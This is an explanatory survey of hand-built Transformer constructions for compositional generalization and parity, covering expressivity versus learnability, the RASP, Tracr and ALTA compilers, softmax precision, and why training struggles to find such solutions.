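# Existence proofs of Transformers that compositionally generalize, and what they show about trained models

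## What it means to express a solution and to learn one

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of symbols in a series of layers. Essentially all large language models in use today are Transformers. What a Transformer computes depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network fits a set of examples. A person can also choose the weights by hand, or write a program in a language designed for this purpose, such as RASP, and translate it into weights. An existence proof shows that some setting of the weights computes a given function. Usually the proof relies on a construction, which is either the explicit weights or a program that translates into them.

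Much of this work concerns tasks in which a model has to recombine familiar parts in a new way. Trained Transformers have often failed at such tasks, and Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, ask whether these failures reflect something changeable about the training or "more fundamental architectural limitations". (Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a related doubt about neural networks in general in 1988.) The answer matters in practice because better data cannot help if the architecture is unable to express a solution. A construction shows that the architecture can express one, but it is harder to say what this implies about trained models.

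### The parts of a Transformer

The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table assigns each token a vector, a list of d numbers. The network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because later layers have no built-in representation of order (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025, *The Transformer Cookbook*). Positions can be encoded as absolute indices (this is token 7) or as relative distances between tokens (this one is two places to the left). This choice can determine whether a construction works on inputs of any length.

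Each layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At every position i the network multiplies the current vector by three weight matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then scores every pair of positions by how well query and key match:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d_key

where d_key is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores for position i into positive attention weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the output at position i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. A layer usually runs several such computations side by side, each known as a head. Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position or positions, because it is easier to reason about.

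The second sublayer, the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It computes W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of ReLU(W₁x + b₁) are the hidden units, and a hand-built network typically uses each one to detect a single condition.

Each of the two sublayers adds its output to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) proposed thinking of this running sum as a residual stream that every sublayer reads from and writes to. This view suits constructions well because a builder can reserve different coordinates of the stream for different variables. Real Transformers also rescale the vectors between sublayers (layer normalization), a step that many constructions leave out.

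An ordinary Transformer has a fixed number of layers, called its depth, so the number of computations it can do one after another does not grow with the input. In an encoder, every position can attend to every other, and the network produces its whole output in one pass. In a decoder, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and the network produces one token at a time, appending each to the input before computing the next. In an encoder-decoder, the decoder also attends to the encoder's output. Decoders can write intermediate steps, which are tokens produced before the answer that the model can attend to later. According to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), these steps vastly increase what a Transformer can compute, so any claim about what Transformers can or cannot do has to state whether it allows them.

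### Compositional generalization

Compositional generalization is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that were each seen in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a small example. A model learns to translate commands into actions, and its training data include these two pairs:

- "jump twice after run" → RUN JUMP JUMP
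- "run and turn left" → RUN LTURN

The model is tested on "jump twice and turn left", for which the correct output is JUMP JUMP LTURN. Its training data included "jump twice", "turn left" and the use of "and" to join two actions, but never all three together. A proper test uses only combinations that are absent from training, so that a model cannot pass by recalling an answer.

People find such examples trivial, but neural networks have a long record of getting them wrong. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks whose training data contained the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence, and which often made errors when it appeared as the object. The paper also finds consistent evidence that networks encode information compositionally, which makes these failures more surprising. One explanation it considers is that networks form such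 encodings only for combinations that appeared in their training data.

### Four claims

Two terms divide the subject. Expressivity concerns which functions a class of networks can compute under some choice of weights. Learnability concerns whether a stated training procedure, given stated data, arrives at weights that compute the function. For an actual model and a target function f, it helps to split the matter further, into four claims:

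1. Some setting of the weights computes f on every input.
2. The training data single out f among all the functions the network can express.
3. A stated training procedure, run on those data, reaches weights that compute f.
4. A given trained model computes f, and does so by the method of the construction.

An existence proof shows that a Transformer can express a solution, but not that it can learn one. Researchers who write constructions tend to be careful about this distinction. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) builds Transformers that carry out standard learning algorithms, and presents the result as a bound on the size that suffices to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" them. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, describe much of the expressivity literature as "largely detached from learnability".

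The list is ordered roughly from the claim that needs the least evidence to the one that needs the most, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. Training can arrive at f even when the data don't determine f, if the procedure happens to be biased toward it. A single model might also compute f by the expected method after a lucky run, even though most runs of the same procedure fail.

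### A truth table with one row missing

A small example shows the difference between expressing a solution and learning one. The exclusive or (XOR) of three bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Suppose a network trains on seven of the eight possible inputs and never sees 111.

| Input | XOR: an odd number of 1s | Alternative: exactly one 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 |
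| 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 (withheld) | 1 | 0 |

Both rules fit everything in the training data, and both are easy to state. They disagree only on the withheld row.

Yang and colleagues give a recipe that puts any truth table, including those for XOR and "exactly one 1", into one feed-forward layer with a hidden unit for each row. The unit for 111 computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which equals 1 on the input 111 and 0 on the other seven. Every other unit is likewise nonzero only on its own row. The output layer multiplies each unit by the answer for its row and adds up the results. The networks for XOR and "exactly one 1" therefore differ only in the output weight on the unit for 111, which is 1 for XOR and 0 for "exactly one 1". That unit is 0 on all seven training rows, so the training error is zero whatever the weight's value, and gradient descent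 (the usual training method, which nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the error) does not change it.

This construction is a feed-forward layer that receives the three bits as input. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, proves the corresponding result for a complete Transformer layer that reads a row of bits. One attention head fetches the bit to the left and another fetches the bit to the right, while the centre bit is already in the residual stream. Eight hidden units then detect the eight possible patterns. Suitable weights exist for all 256 rules on three bits, including the two in the table. Because the same proof covers XOR and the other rule in the table, it gives no reason to expect training to produce XOR. Gray calls the theorem "a capacity statement about the architecture" and does not claim that training must find those weights.

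High expressivity can even make learning harder. If the network could compute only parities (XORs of a chosen subset of the bits), just one rule would fit the seven rows. Because it can compute all 256 rules, two of them fit. With k rows missing, 2ᵏ rules would fit.

For some networks, it is possible to check whether a dataset allows only one best-fitting function. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) does this for a single layer of attention without softmax. It maps each training input to a list of features and tests whether the data cover every direction in the space of those features (formally, whether a certain matrix has full rank). If they do, and some network of this type fits the data exactly, then every best-fitting network computes the same function on all inputs. The truth table fails the analogous test because a rule on three bits has eight free values and seven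 rows fix only seven. This result does not provide a comparable test for deep Transformers with softmax.

Training does in the end produce one answer for the withheld row. A trained network rarely has one tidy unit per row. Its units respond to many inputs at once, so what it learns on seven rows spills over to the eighth, and the direction of the spill depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training method. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) offers a candidate rule for it: write the possible completions as polynomials, and training will tend towards the one of lowest degree. In the XOR case, code the bits 0 and 1 as +1 and −1. XOR is then the product x₁x₂x₃, of degree three. The polynomial

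1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃

has degree two and agrees with the product on all seven training rows. On the withheld row it equals +7 where the correct value is −1. A learner with this preference would get the row wrong.

Experiments on small parity tasks bear this out. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on the parity of two bits with one combination withheld. Over five runs, the standard model scored 100% on the combinations it had seen and 0% on the withheld one. On a harder task built from triples of bits, the scores were about 94% and 4%. They then added a learnable mask to the attention scores, set by hand at the start to favour the interactions that the true rule needs, and accuracy on the unseen two-bit case rose to 100%. Setting the initial query and key weights to produce the same attention pattern left it at 0%. They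 suggest that training erases a pattern stored in those weights, whereas the mask persists. If so, even starting close to part of a known solution does not guarantee that training stays there. The mask also relies on prior knowledge of the answer's structure, so its success is evidence of what the architecture can be steered to learn, but only weak evidence of what it would learn unaided.

The lowest-degree rule has exceptions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports a Transformer trained on the logical AND of 20 bits, with data in which the last five bits never mattered. It reached 100% on unseen inputs where those bits decided the answer, which the lowest-degree rule fails to predict. The training data had left the function open, and training found the intended one anyway. (A trained network can also recover a missing XOR row when it has to predict several steps ahead,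 since errors on that row then disturb later steps that it does see.)

There are also theorems about training, but they hold only under narrow conditions. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025) concerns inputs in which only a few of many bits matter. In its experiments, with inputs of 40 to 600 bits, the number of examples needed for success grew roughly in proportion to the input length. The training procedure in such a theorem may also differ from those used in practice. For example, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues analyse a learner that draws weights at random until a draw fits the data.

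Even a perfect score on all eight rows would not show how a network computes the answer. One network might count the 1s and check whether the total is odd, while another might go through the bits in order and flip a stored value at each 1. Both methods give the same outputs on every three-bit input, so input-output tests can't distinguish them there, though they may well differ on longer inputs. Finding out which method a model uses requires looking inside it.

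### Why impossibility results bind trained models

An existence proof shows that at least one setting of a Transformer's weights solves a task, but training may never come near that setting. Proofs that a Transformer cannot do something also apply to trained models, because they cover every setting of the weights. For this reason, Strobl and colleagues call expressivity "a prerequisite for trainability". *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) derives minimum sizes that a Transformer needs to approximate certain functions, "and hence also" to learn them.

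Papers in this area use "lower bound" in conflicting ways. Strobl and colleagues use it for a result about what Transformers can do. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on large language models, uses "upper bound" for constructions and "lower bound" for proofs that any adequate model must exceed some size. The terms "possibility result" and "impossibility result" avoid this ambiguity.

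An impossibility result holds only under its assumptions, and small changes to them can remove it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) collects several such results. A fixed-depth encoder with softmax attention that stores each number in a fixed number of bits can recognize only sets of strings in the class AC⁰, which covers what circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can compute from AND, OR and NOT gates. Majority, the problem of deciding whether more than half of the input bits are 1, is outside AC⁰, so no amount of training will make such an encoder solve it correctly for inputs of every length. If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input length, the limit becomes TC⁰, a larger class whose circuits also have majority gates, and the result no longer rules out majority. Intermediate steps raise the limit much further. Decoders with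 a form of hard attention, logarithmic precision and a polynomial number of these steps recognize exactly what an ordinary computer can decide in polynomial time.

Most of these limits also concern inputs of unbounded length. A large enough network may still test for a majority on all inputs of up to 100 bits, even if it cannot do so at every length.

If a proof shows that weights for f exist, then the architecture can express f under the proof's assumptions, and a failure to learn f under them must have some other cause. Those assumptions include the size of the model. For example, a construction that uses a separate layer for every input symbol needs 40 layers for 40 symbols, so it leaves open whether a model with 12 layers could do the task.

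## How a program is turned into Transformer weights

Choosing a Transformer's weights one number at a time is slow and error-prone, so researchers often start from a program in which each operation matches a part of the network. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a language for such programs, RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which later tools build on.

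A RASP program turns sequences into other sequences of the same length. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as a feed-forward layer does. A select operation compares every pair of positions and returns a table of true and false entries, which corresponds to an attention pattern. For each position, an aggregate operation then averages the values at the positions marked true in that position's row of the table. If a row selects two positions that hold 10 and 20, the result is 15. To reverse a word, a program selects, for each position, the position equally far from the other end, then aggregates the letters.

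### From variables to coordinates

The translation is easiest to follow on a small program. Take inputs of up to three letters, each A or B, and mark every B that comes directly after an A. The program needs five variables at each position:

| Variable | Possible values | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| token | A, B | the input letter |
| position | 1, 2, 3 | the position's own index |
| left | 1, 2, 3 | the index of the position to the left |
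| previous | A, B | empty |
| mark | no, yes | no |

The first position has no left neighbour, so its "left" variable holds its own index.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights. It gives every possible value of a variable its own coordinate in the residual stream, which holds 1 if the variable has that value and 0 otherwise (a one-hot encoding). Shaw and colleagues use the same encoding in ALTA. The example needs 12 coordinates, and a B at position 2 starts out as

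token (0, 1), position (0, 1, 0), left (1, 0, 0), previous (0, 0), mark (1, 0).

The token embedding table fills the first block with these numbers, and the position embedding table fills the rest. Both compilers can also store a quantity, such as a fraction, as its numerical value in a single coordinate.

### An attention head that fetches the previous token

For each position, the head has to select the position whose index equals "left" and copy its token into "previous". The query matrix W_Q therefore reads the "left" block, the key matrix W_K reads the "position" block, and the value matrix W_V reads the "token" block. Each row of the table below is a row of one of these matrices. The table omits the columns for "mark", which contain only zeros.

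| | token A | token B | pos. 1 | pos. 2 | pos. 3 | left 1 | left 2 | left 3 | prev. A | prev. B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q, row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W_Q, row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W_Q, row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| W_K, row 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W_K, row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
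| W_K, row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W_V, row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W_V, row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fourth matrix, the output matrix, takes the two numbers that the head has fetched and adds them to the "previous" block. On the input A B B, the head computes the following:

| Position | Token | Query | Scores for positions 1, 2, 3 | Fetched value |
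|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0), i.e. A |
| 2 | B | (1, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0), i.e. A |
| 3 | B | (0, 1, 0) | 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1), i.e. B |

The last column assumes hard attention. Softmax applied to the scores 1, 0, 0 would put only 58% of the weight on the right position. The usual remedy is to multiply W_Q by a large constant, which stretches the gap between the scores. Tracr and ALTA both use 100 by default. (The division by √d_key only rescales the scores, so the builder can fold it into this constant.)

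Softmax causes another difficulty when a row of the select table is empty. RASP then returns a default value, but attention weights always add up to 1, so they can't all be zero. Lindner and colleagues require every input to begin with a special start token and give it a score of ½, between the 0 of unselected positions and the 1 of selected ones. The head therefore attends to the start token only when no other position is selected.

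The start token also makes it possible to count with attention, which only averages values. The start token is given value 1 and every other position value 0. If the start token gets the same attention score as the selected positions, a head that selects w positions outputs 1/(1 + w), and the next feed-forward layer converts this to w.

### If-then rules as feed-forward units

What remains is the rule itself: if the token is B, the previous token is A and the mark is "no", change the mark to "yes". ALTA gives each rule one hidden unit. The unit has an input weight of 1 for every condition in the rule, and a bias of 1 − N, where N is the number of conditions. Here N is 3, so the unit computes

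ReLU(token B + previous A + mark no − 2).

This unit outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1, like the unit for the row 111 in the truth-table example. On A B B the sums of the three inputs are 2, 3 and 2, so the unit is active only at the second position. Its output weights are −1 for "mark no" and +1 for "mark yes", so adding its output to the residual stream at that position changes the mark from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

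Two more units empty the "previous" block by subtracting its contents. These units are unnecessary in the example, which needs only one layer, but a program that uses the same head again in a later layer needs them. The head adds its output to the block, so without them the new value would be mixed with the old one.

Many other functions have standard recipes, which Yang and colleagues collect. For example, two hidden units are enough to choose between numbers u and v in the range from 0 to 1, depending on a bit p:

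ReLU(u + p − 1) + ReLU(v − p).

This equals u if p is 1 and v if p is 0. Minimum, maximum, addition and multiplication by a constant are also exact. Comparisons are approximate, because a test such as "is z greater than 0?" jumps from 0 to 1 and a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions. The recipe replaces the jump with a steep slope and gives wrong answers for values of z on the slope, so builders have to make sure that no such values occur. The product of two variables is also approximate, and its recipe uses a smoother activation function than ReLU.

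### Proving the network correct

Induction over the layers proves that the finished network matches the program. The claim is that, after every layer, the vector at each position exactly encodes the program's variables at that stage. This holds at the start because the embedding tables write the starting values. If the claim holds before a layer, then under hard attention each head attends to exactly the positions that its select operation picks out, and adds the result to an empty block. Each hidden unit then equals 1 if its rule applies and 0 otherwise. ALTA allows at most one rule to change a given variable at a time, so adding all the changes to the stream gives the encoding of the new values. The claim therefore holds after every layer, including the last, where an output matrix reads off the answer.

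Shaw and colleagues write the feed-forward part of this argument as an equation:

f(e(V)) = e(R(V))

Let V be an assignment of values to the variables, e(V) its encoding, R the function that applies the program's rules, and f the compiled feed-forward layer with its residual connection. Encoding the values and then applying f gives the same vector as applying the rules and then encoding the result, so f(e(V)) = e(R(V)).

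If the attention is softmax, the encodings are only approximately right, and the proof has to account for the error. Yang and colleagues show that each type of sublayer increases an incoming error by at most some constant factor K. These factors multiply across layers, so an error that is harmless in one layer could make a deep construction fail. One remedy is to use feed-forward layers to round values back to 0 or 1 while the error is still small.

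### How much weight softmax loses

Suppose that the right key scores b above n − 1 rivals, which all have the same score. Softmax gives each rival e^(−b) times the weight of the right key, so the share of the weight that goes to the wrong places is

(n − 1)e^(−b) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−b)).

| Input length n | Weight lost at b = 10 | b needed to lose only 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 31% | 13.8 |
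| 1,000,000 | 98% | 18.4 |

A head that works almost perfectly on 100 tokens can therefore fail on 10,000 with the same weights. If the worked example ran at that length with b = 10, and every competing position held a B, the "previous" block would contain (0.69, 0.31) instead of (1, 0). The hidden unit for the rule would then output 0.69, and any later layer would receive this inexact mark as input.

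The required gap grows only with the logarithm of the length, so a builder who knows the maximum length N can scale the scores enough in advance. For values that are 0 or 1, Yang and colleagues multiply the queries by ln(8N)/γ, where γ is the original gap between the highest score and the next. The error is then at most ¼, which a feed-forward layer can remove by rounding.

Another option is to choose scores that decrease with distance from the target position. If the position code contains both j and j², a head looking for position q can give position j the score 2qj − j², which is highest at j = q. The immediate neighbours score 1 less, the next ones 4 less, and those after that 9 less. If these scores are multiplied by 10, the head puts less than 0.01% of its attention weight on other positions, however long the input is. But the squares become large, and a 32-bit floating-point number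 can represent every whole number exactly only up to about 16.8 million, which is the square of 4,096. Past position 4,096, rounding may therefore make the scores of neighbouring positions indistinguishable.

With the compilers' default scale of 100, the loss is negligible for any input that would fit in a computer. But weights like these would be hard to reach by training, because the gradient through softmax shrinks towards zero as attention concentrates on one position, even if it is the wrong one. Gradient descent therefore has almost no signal for adjusting a head this sharp.

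### RASP, Tracr and ALTA compared

The three systems differ in what a program may contain and in what comes out.

| | RASP | Tracr | ALTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | numbers of heads and layers | weights, separate for each layer | weights that all layers share |
| Loops | none that depend on the input | none that depend on the input | yes, one pass per layer |
| Conditions for select | any comparison, with "and", "or" and "not" | one comparison of two variables | equality, or membership in a set |
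| Functions at one position | unrestricted | dense lookup tables | sparse lists of rules |

The tool that Weiss and colleagues published for RASP traces which operations in a program depend on which, and works out how many layers and heads a Transformer would need. It does not produce weights, and they describe a full translation into weights as beyond the scope of their work. To test the predicted sizes, they trained four Transformers of the predicted size on each of eight tasks, such as reversing, sorting and counting letters. For seven of the tasks, the best model got more than 99.5% of the test cases right. With one layer fewer, average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1% on reversing and from 99.0% to 40.5% on a harder counting task.

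Sorting was the exception, because removing a layer barely affected it (99.8% against 99.0%). The smaller models spread their attention almost evenly over the input. Weiss and colleagues infer that these models had learned to count how often each symbol occurs, which is enough to write out the sorted sequence when the alphabet is small. The size given by the program was therefore sufficient but larger than necessary. On reversing, one head of the trained model matched the program's select pattern, but another seemed to find the input's length in a different way from the program.

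Tracr produces weights, but it restricts the language. One restriction comes from how attention works. Suppose a head should select the positions that meet condition 1 or condition 2. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 to positions that meet both conditions and 1 to those that meet only one. The compiler then multiplies the scores by 100, so the positions with a 2 take almost all the weight. The same method works for "and", because only the positions with a 2 should count. Lindner and colleagues prove that "or" has this problem in all but special cases. The programmer can get around it by creating a variable that holds pairs of values, but the number of possible pairs is the number of values of the first variable times the number of values of the second.

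Tracr's feed-forward layers grow in the same way because they list every combination of input values. Shaw and colleagues give the example of checking whether a string is in a vocabulary. For five-letter strings from a 26-letter alphabet, a full table has 26⁵ entries, or about 11.9 million. ALTA needs one rule for each word in the vocabulary, because combinations that no rule covers leave the variables unchanged and use no hidden units.

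ALTA's other main addition is loops. All layers share the same weights, so each layer runs one more round of the same program. If a program specifies a stopping condition, it compiles to a Universal Transformer, which applies its layer a variable number of times. The number of steps can then grow with the input while the number of weights stays fixed. ALTA has limited support for numerical computation and does not support outputting probability distributions, as language models do. C-RASP, a related language, allows only counting and comparison, to support proofs about length generalization.

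### Which idealizations matter

Constructions simplify the real architecture, and some simplifications weaken the result much more than others. Hard attention is fairly harmless if the right key scores clearly higher than the others and the input length is limited, since large scores then make softmax nearly as sharp. It matters more in constructions that rely on a rule for breaking ties. One recipe for fetching the previous token gives positions alternating labels of −1 and +1, has each position attend to the opposite label, and takes the rightmost match. Under plain softmax, the same head would average over every earlier position with that label. Adding a small score bonus for later positions can break the ties, but it leaves a very narrow margin.

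Leaving out layer normalization is often only a convenience. In the worked example, all vectors at the same stage have the same number of 1s, and so the same mean and variance. Normalization would shift and rescale them all identically, and the builder could adjust the weights to compensate. With numerical variables, the rescaling can differ from position to position and distort the values. Normalization can also add expressive power. Yang and colleagues describe constructions that use it to amplify very small differences, and Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that how a proof models this step can drastically change the architecture's expressivity.

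Numerical precision matters mainly for counting. A head that averages over n positions produces fractions in steps of 1/n, and the number of bits needed to tell them apart grows with log n. One-hot lookups need much less precision, and some constructions, including ones tested on Sudoku, are designed for low precision.

The maximum length matters most for generalization. The head above needs a coordinate for every position, so it would need new weights for an input of four letters. A proof of this kind shows that for every length N some network handles inputs up to N, but not that one network handles all lengths, which is a much stronger claim. Yang and colleagues add that the weights for each length should be easy to compute from N, because otherwise the weights could encode answers to unsolvable problems. Real models also have a maximum length, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens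 as an example. A one-hot code would then need 256,000 coordinates for each variable that holds a position. Using nearly perpendicular vectors instead can reduce this to a number proportional to the logarithm of N.

An existence proof can use hand-chosen embeddings, but they affect whether training could find the solution. In the example, the embedding table supplies the index of the left neighbour, which a trained model would have to learn to encode. If it learns a separate vector for each position, the training examples provide no signal for the vectors of positions that never occur in them.

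### Programs, compiled weights and trained weights

A construction may be run only in an interpreter, which executes the program's operations symbolically. A correct result there confirms the program but doesn't test any weights. For example, *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) presents a RASP program that runs in the interpreter, and calls the language "theoretically compilable" to weights. The step from such a program to a Transformer rests on a general argument, which doesn't establish how large the network would be or how much rounding errors would affect it.

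ALTA comes with an interpreter and a compiler, and Shaw and colleagues compare the two. Their compiled network for addition gave the right answer for every sampled pair of numbers with up to 50 digits. Lindner and colleagues compiled RASP programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had described, after modifying a few of them. Work on writing weights directly has since extended beyond compilers. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) is about an AI agent that writes new capabilities into the weights of language models.

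Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. According to *InterpBench* (2024), most of the weights and activations in a network compiled by Tracr are zero, and the network uses only a small part of its activations for the task. In the worked example, the query matrix has 36 entries, counting the columns for "mark", and only three are nonzero. Compiled networks also lack superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has coordinates by letting the features overlap. *InterpBench* treats these differences as a serious problem for researchers who use compiled networks to test methods of finding algorithms inside trained models, since a method could work on compiled weights and fail on trained ones.

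The tidiness of compiled weights comes from the compiler, not the algorithm. The Transformers in *InterpBench* follow known algorithms, but their weights and activations resemble those of naturally trained models. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs for a single task, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count duplicates. Sun and Toneva turned each program into a Transformer and produced 100 variants of it with different weights and architectures, constrained to keep the same algorithm. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate. Many different sets of weights can therefore implement the same algorithm.

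Lindner and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent could compress a compiled model. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only one matrix, which maps the residual stream to fewer coordinates. The training penalized wrong answers and departures from each layer's original output. For a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", training reduced the residual stream from 14 coordinates to 6 with no loss of accuracy, and removed the information about irrelevant letters.

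A compressed sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's (their average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match). The compiled network had stored each token's target position as a one-hot block, and the compressed network appeared to store it as a single number. Training changed how the network represented this key variable even though it started from a correct construction, with nearly everything fixed and an explicit penalty for deviating. A model trained from random weights has far more freedom to depart from the construction.

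## Parity: three hand-built solutions and what training finds instead

The parity of a string of bits is odd if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and even otherwise. For example, 101 has even parity and 10110 has odd parity. In the usual version of the task, a model reads a string of any length and outputs 1 for odd or 0 for even.

A person can find the parity of a bit string by reading from left to right and remembering a single bit, which starts at 0 and flips at every 1. If xᵢ is the i-th symbol and pᵢ is the parity of the first i symbols, then pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ XOR xᵢ. The whole task is one operation on two bits, repeated for each symbol. A model that had learned this step and how to repeat it could handle strings of any length, so researchers train models on short strings and test them on longer ones. Transformers usually fail this test unless they can write intermediate steps.

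### Early limits and constructions

The first theoretical results were negative. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied Transformers whose number of layers and heads does not grow with the input. One theorem covers hard attention in which each head attends to exactly one position. For any such Transformer, one can fix a small share of the input bits so that the heads attend to them and ignore almost all the others. Repeating this layer by layer leaves an output that depends on at most c of the unfixed bits, where c does not grow with input length. A long enough input therefore contains an unfixed bit that does not affect the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model gets one of the two strings wrong.

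The limit is weaker for softmax attention. Hahn assumes that the functions inside the network are Lipschitz, so a small change in their input can cause only a proportionally small change in their output. Changing one of n input symbols then changes the final vector by at most a constant times 1/n. (A recurrent network has no such limit, because it carries a state from one symbol to the next, and one flipped bit can flip that whole state.) As strings get longer, the Transformer's outputs for odd and even strings move closer together and its confidence falls to chance level. But it could still be right every time, since it only needs to give the correct answer a probability above 0.5, such as 0.5001.

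In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer Transformer that does this. Its input has length n, including an extra symbol at position 0. Let k be the number of 1s.

1. A head in the first layer attends equally to every position, and so computes the average k/n. It gets 1/n in the same way, from the extra symbol.
2. Each position i compares k/n with its own position code, i/n. Three hidden units compute ReLU((k − i − 1)/n), ReLU((k − i)/n) and ReLU((k − i + 1)/n), and the output weights 1, −2 and 1 combine them. The result is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else.
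3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The network subtracts the second head's output from the first's, which gives a positive number if k is odd and a negative number if k is even.

For the string 101, n is 4 and k is 2. The mark lands on position 2, which is even, so the output is negative.

When n is even, the size of the output is 2·tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the two heads favour their positions. At n = 1,000 this is at most 0.000002, so the model gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5000005. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols and it made no mistakes. They then showed that layer normalization can magnify the output until the model is as confident as desired at every length. This requires setting a small constant in the normalization formula to zero, but in practice that constant is always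 kept positive for numerical stability.

They also trained Transformers with the same numbers of layers and heads and the same position codes. Neither these models nor models with many other settings learned parity. To see why their solution is hard to find, they varied the one weight that computes k/n, whose correct value is 1. The error oscillated rapidly as the weight moved away from 1, because small changes in this weight change the model's count of ones. If the weight is 0.2% too large, the model treats a string with 500 ones as if it had 501, and the answer flips. These oscillations give gradient descent little useful direction.

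Later constructions removed some unrealistic features. The position code i/n changes with the input length, and *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) replaces it with one that does not, but adds a third layer. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, point out that this version works only if every position can attend to all the others, and that it gives no bound on how fast the position code grows. Their construction uses four layers of softmax attention, no layer normalization, and a position code that grows only polynomially. It works whether or not attention is restricted to earlier positions, as it is in a decoder.

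Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that a single layer of fixed size cannot compute parity at every length. The result requires a fixed size because a one-layer solution is easy to build if the feed-forward part may grow with the input, according to *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026).

### Why nearby weights compute something else

These constructions do not explain why training has such trouble with parity. One explanation uses sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped on its own, and the function's average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of length n. For parity, the average is n, the maximum, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For majority, it grows only like √n, because few strings are close enough to a tie for one flip to matter. For a function that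 returns the first bit, it is 1.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, connect this property to the weights. They prove that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers needs either large weights or strong magnification by layer normalization to compute a highly sensitive function on long inputs. Small changes to the weights upset this magnification. Their main theorem concerns sharpness, which they define as the average squared change in the output when every weight moves slightly in a random direction. For a Transformer that outputs +1 or −1, and whose vectors are wide compared with its depth, the sharpness on very long inputs is at least roughly

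average sensitivity / n.

As n grows, this bound falls to 0 for majority and the first-bit function but stays at 1 for parity, which is the error of a model that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. However small the change to the weights, it causes this much error on strings beyond some length. A model very close to a solution that is correct for all lengths will therefore still fail on long enough strings.

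Hahn and Rofin also trained encoders on single lengths from 4 to 30, ten times for each function and length, and measured sharpness in the runs that succeeded. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits. In 39 successful runs on parity at length 25, the error dropped suddenly, and sharpness jumped at the same moment. Transformers can therefore learn parity at one moderate length, and the difficulty is finding a solution that also works at other lengths.

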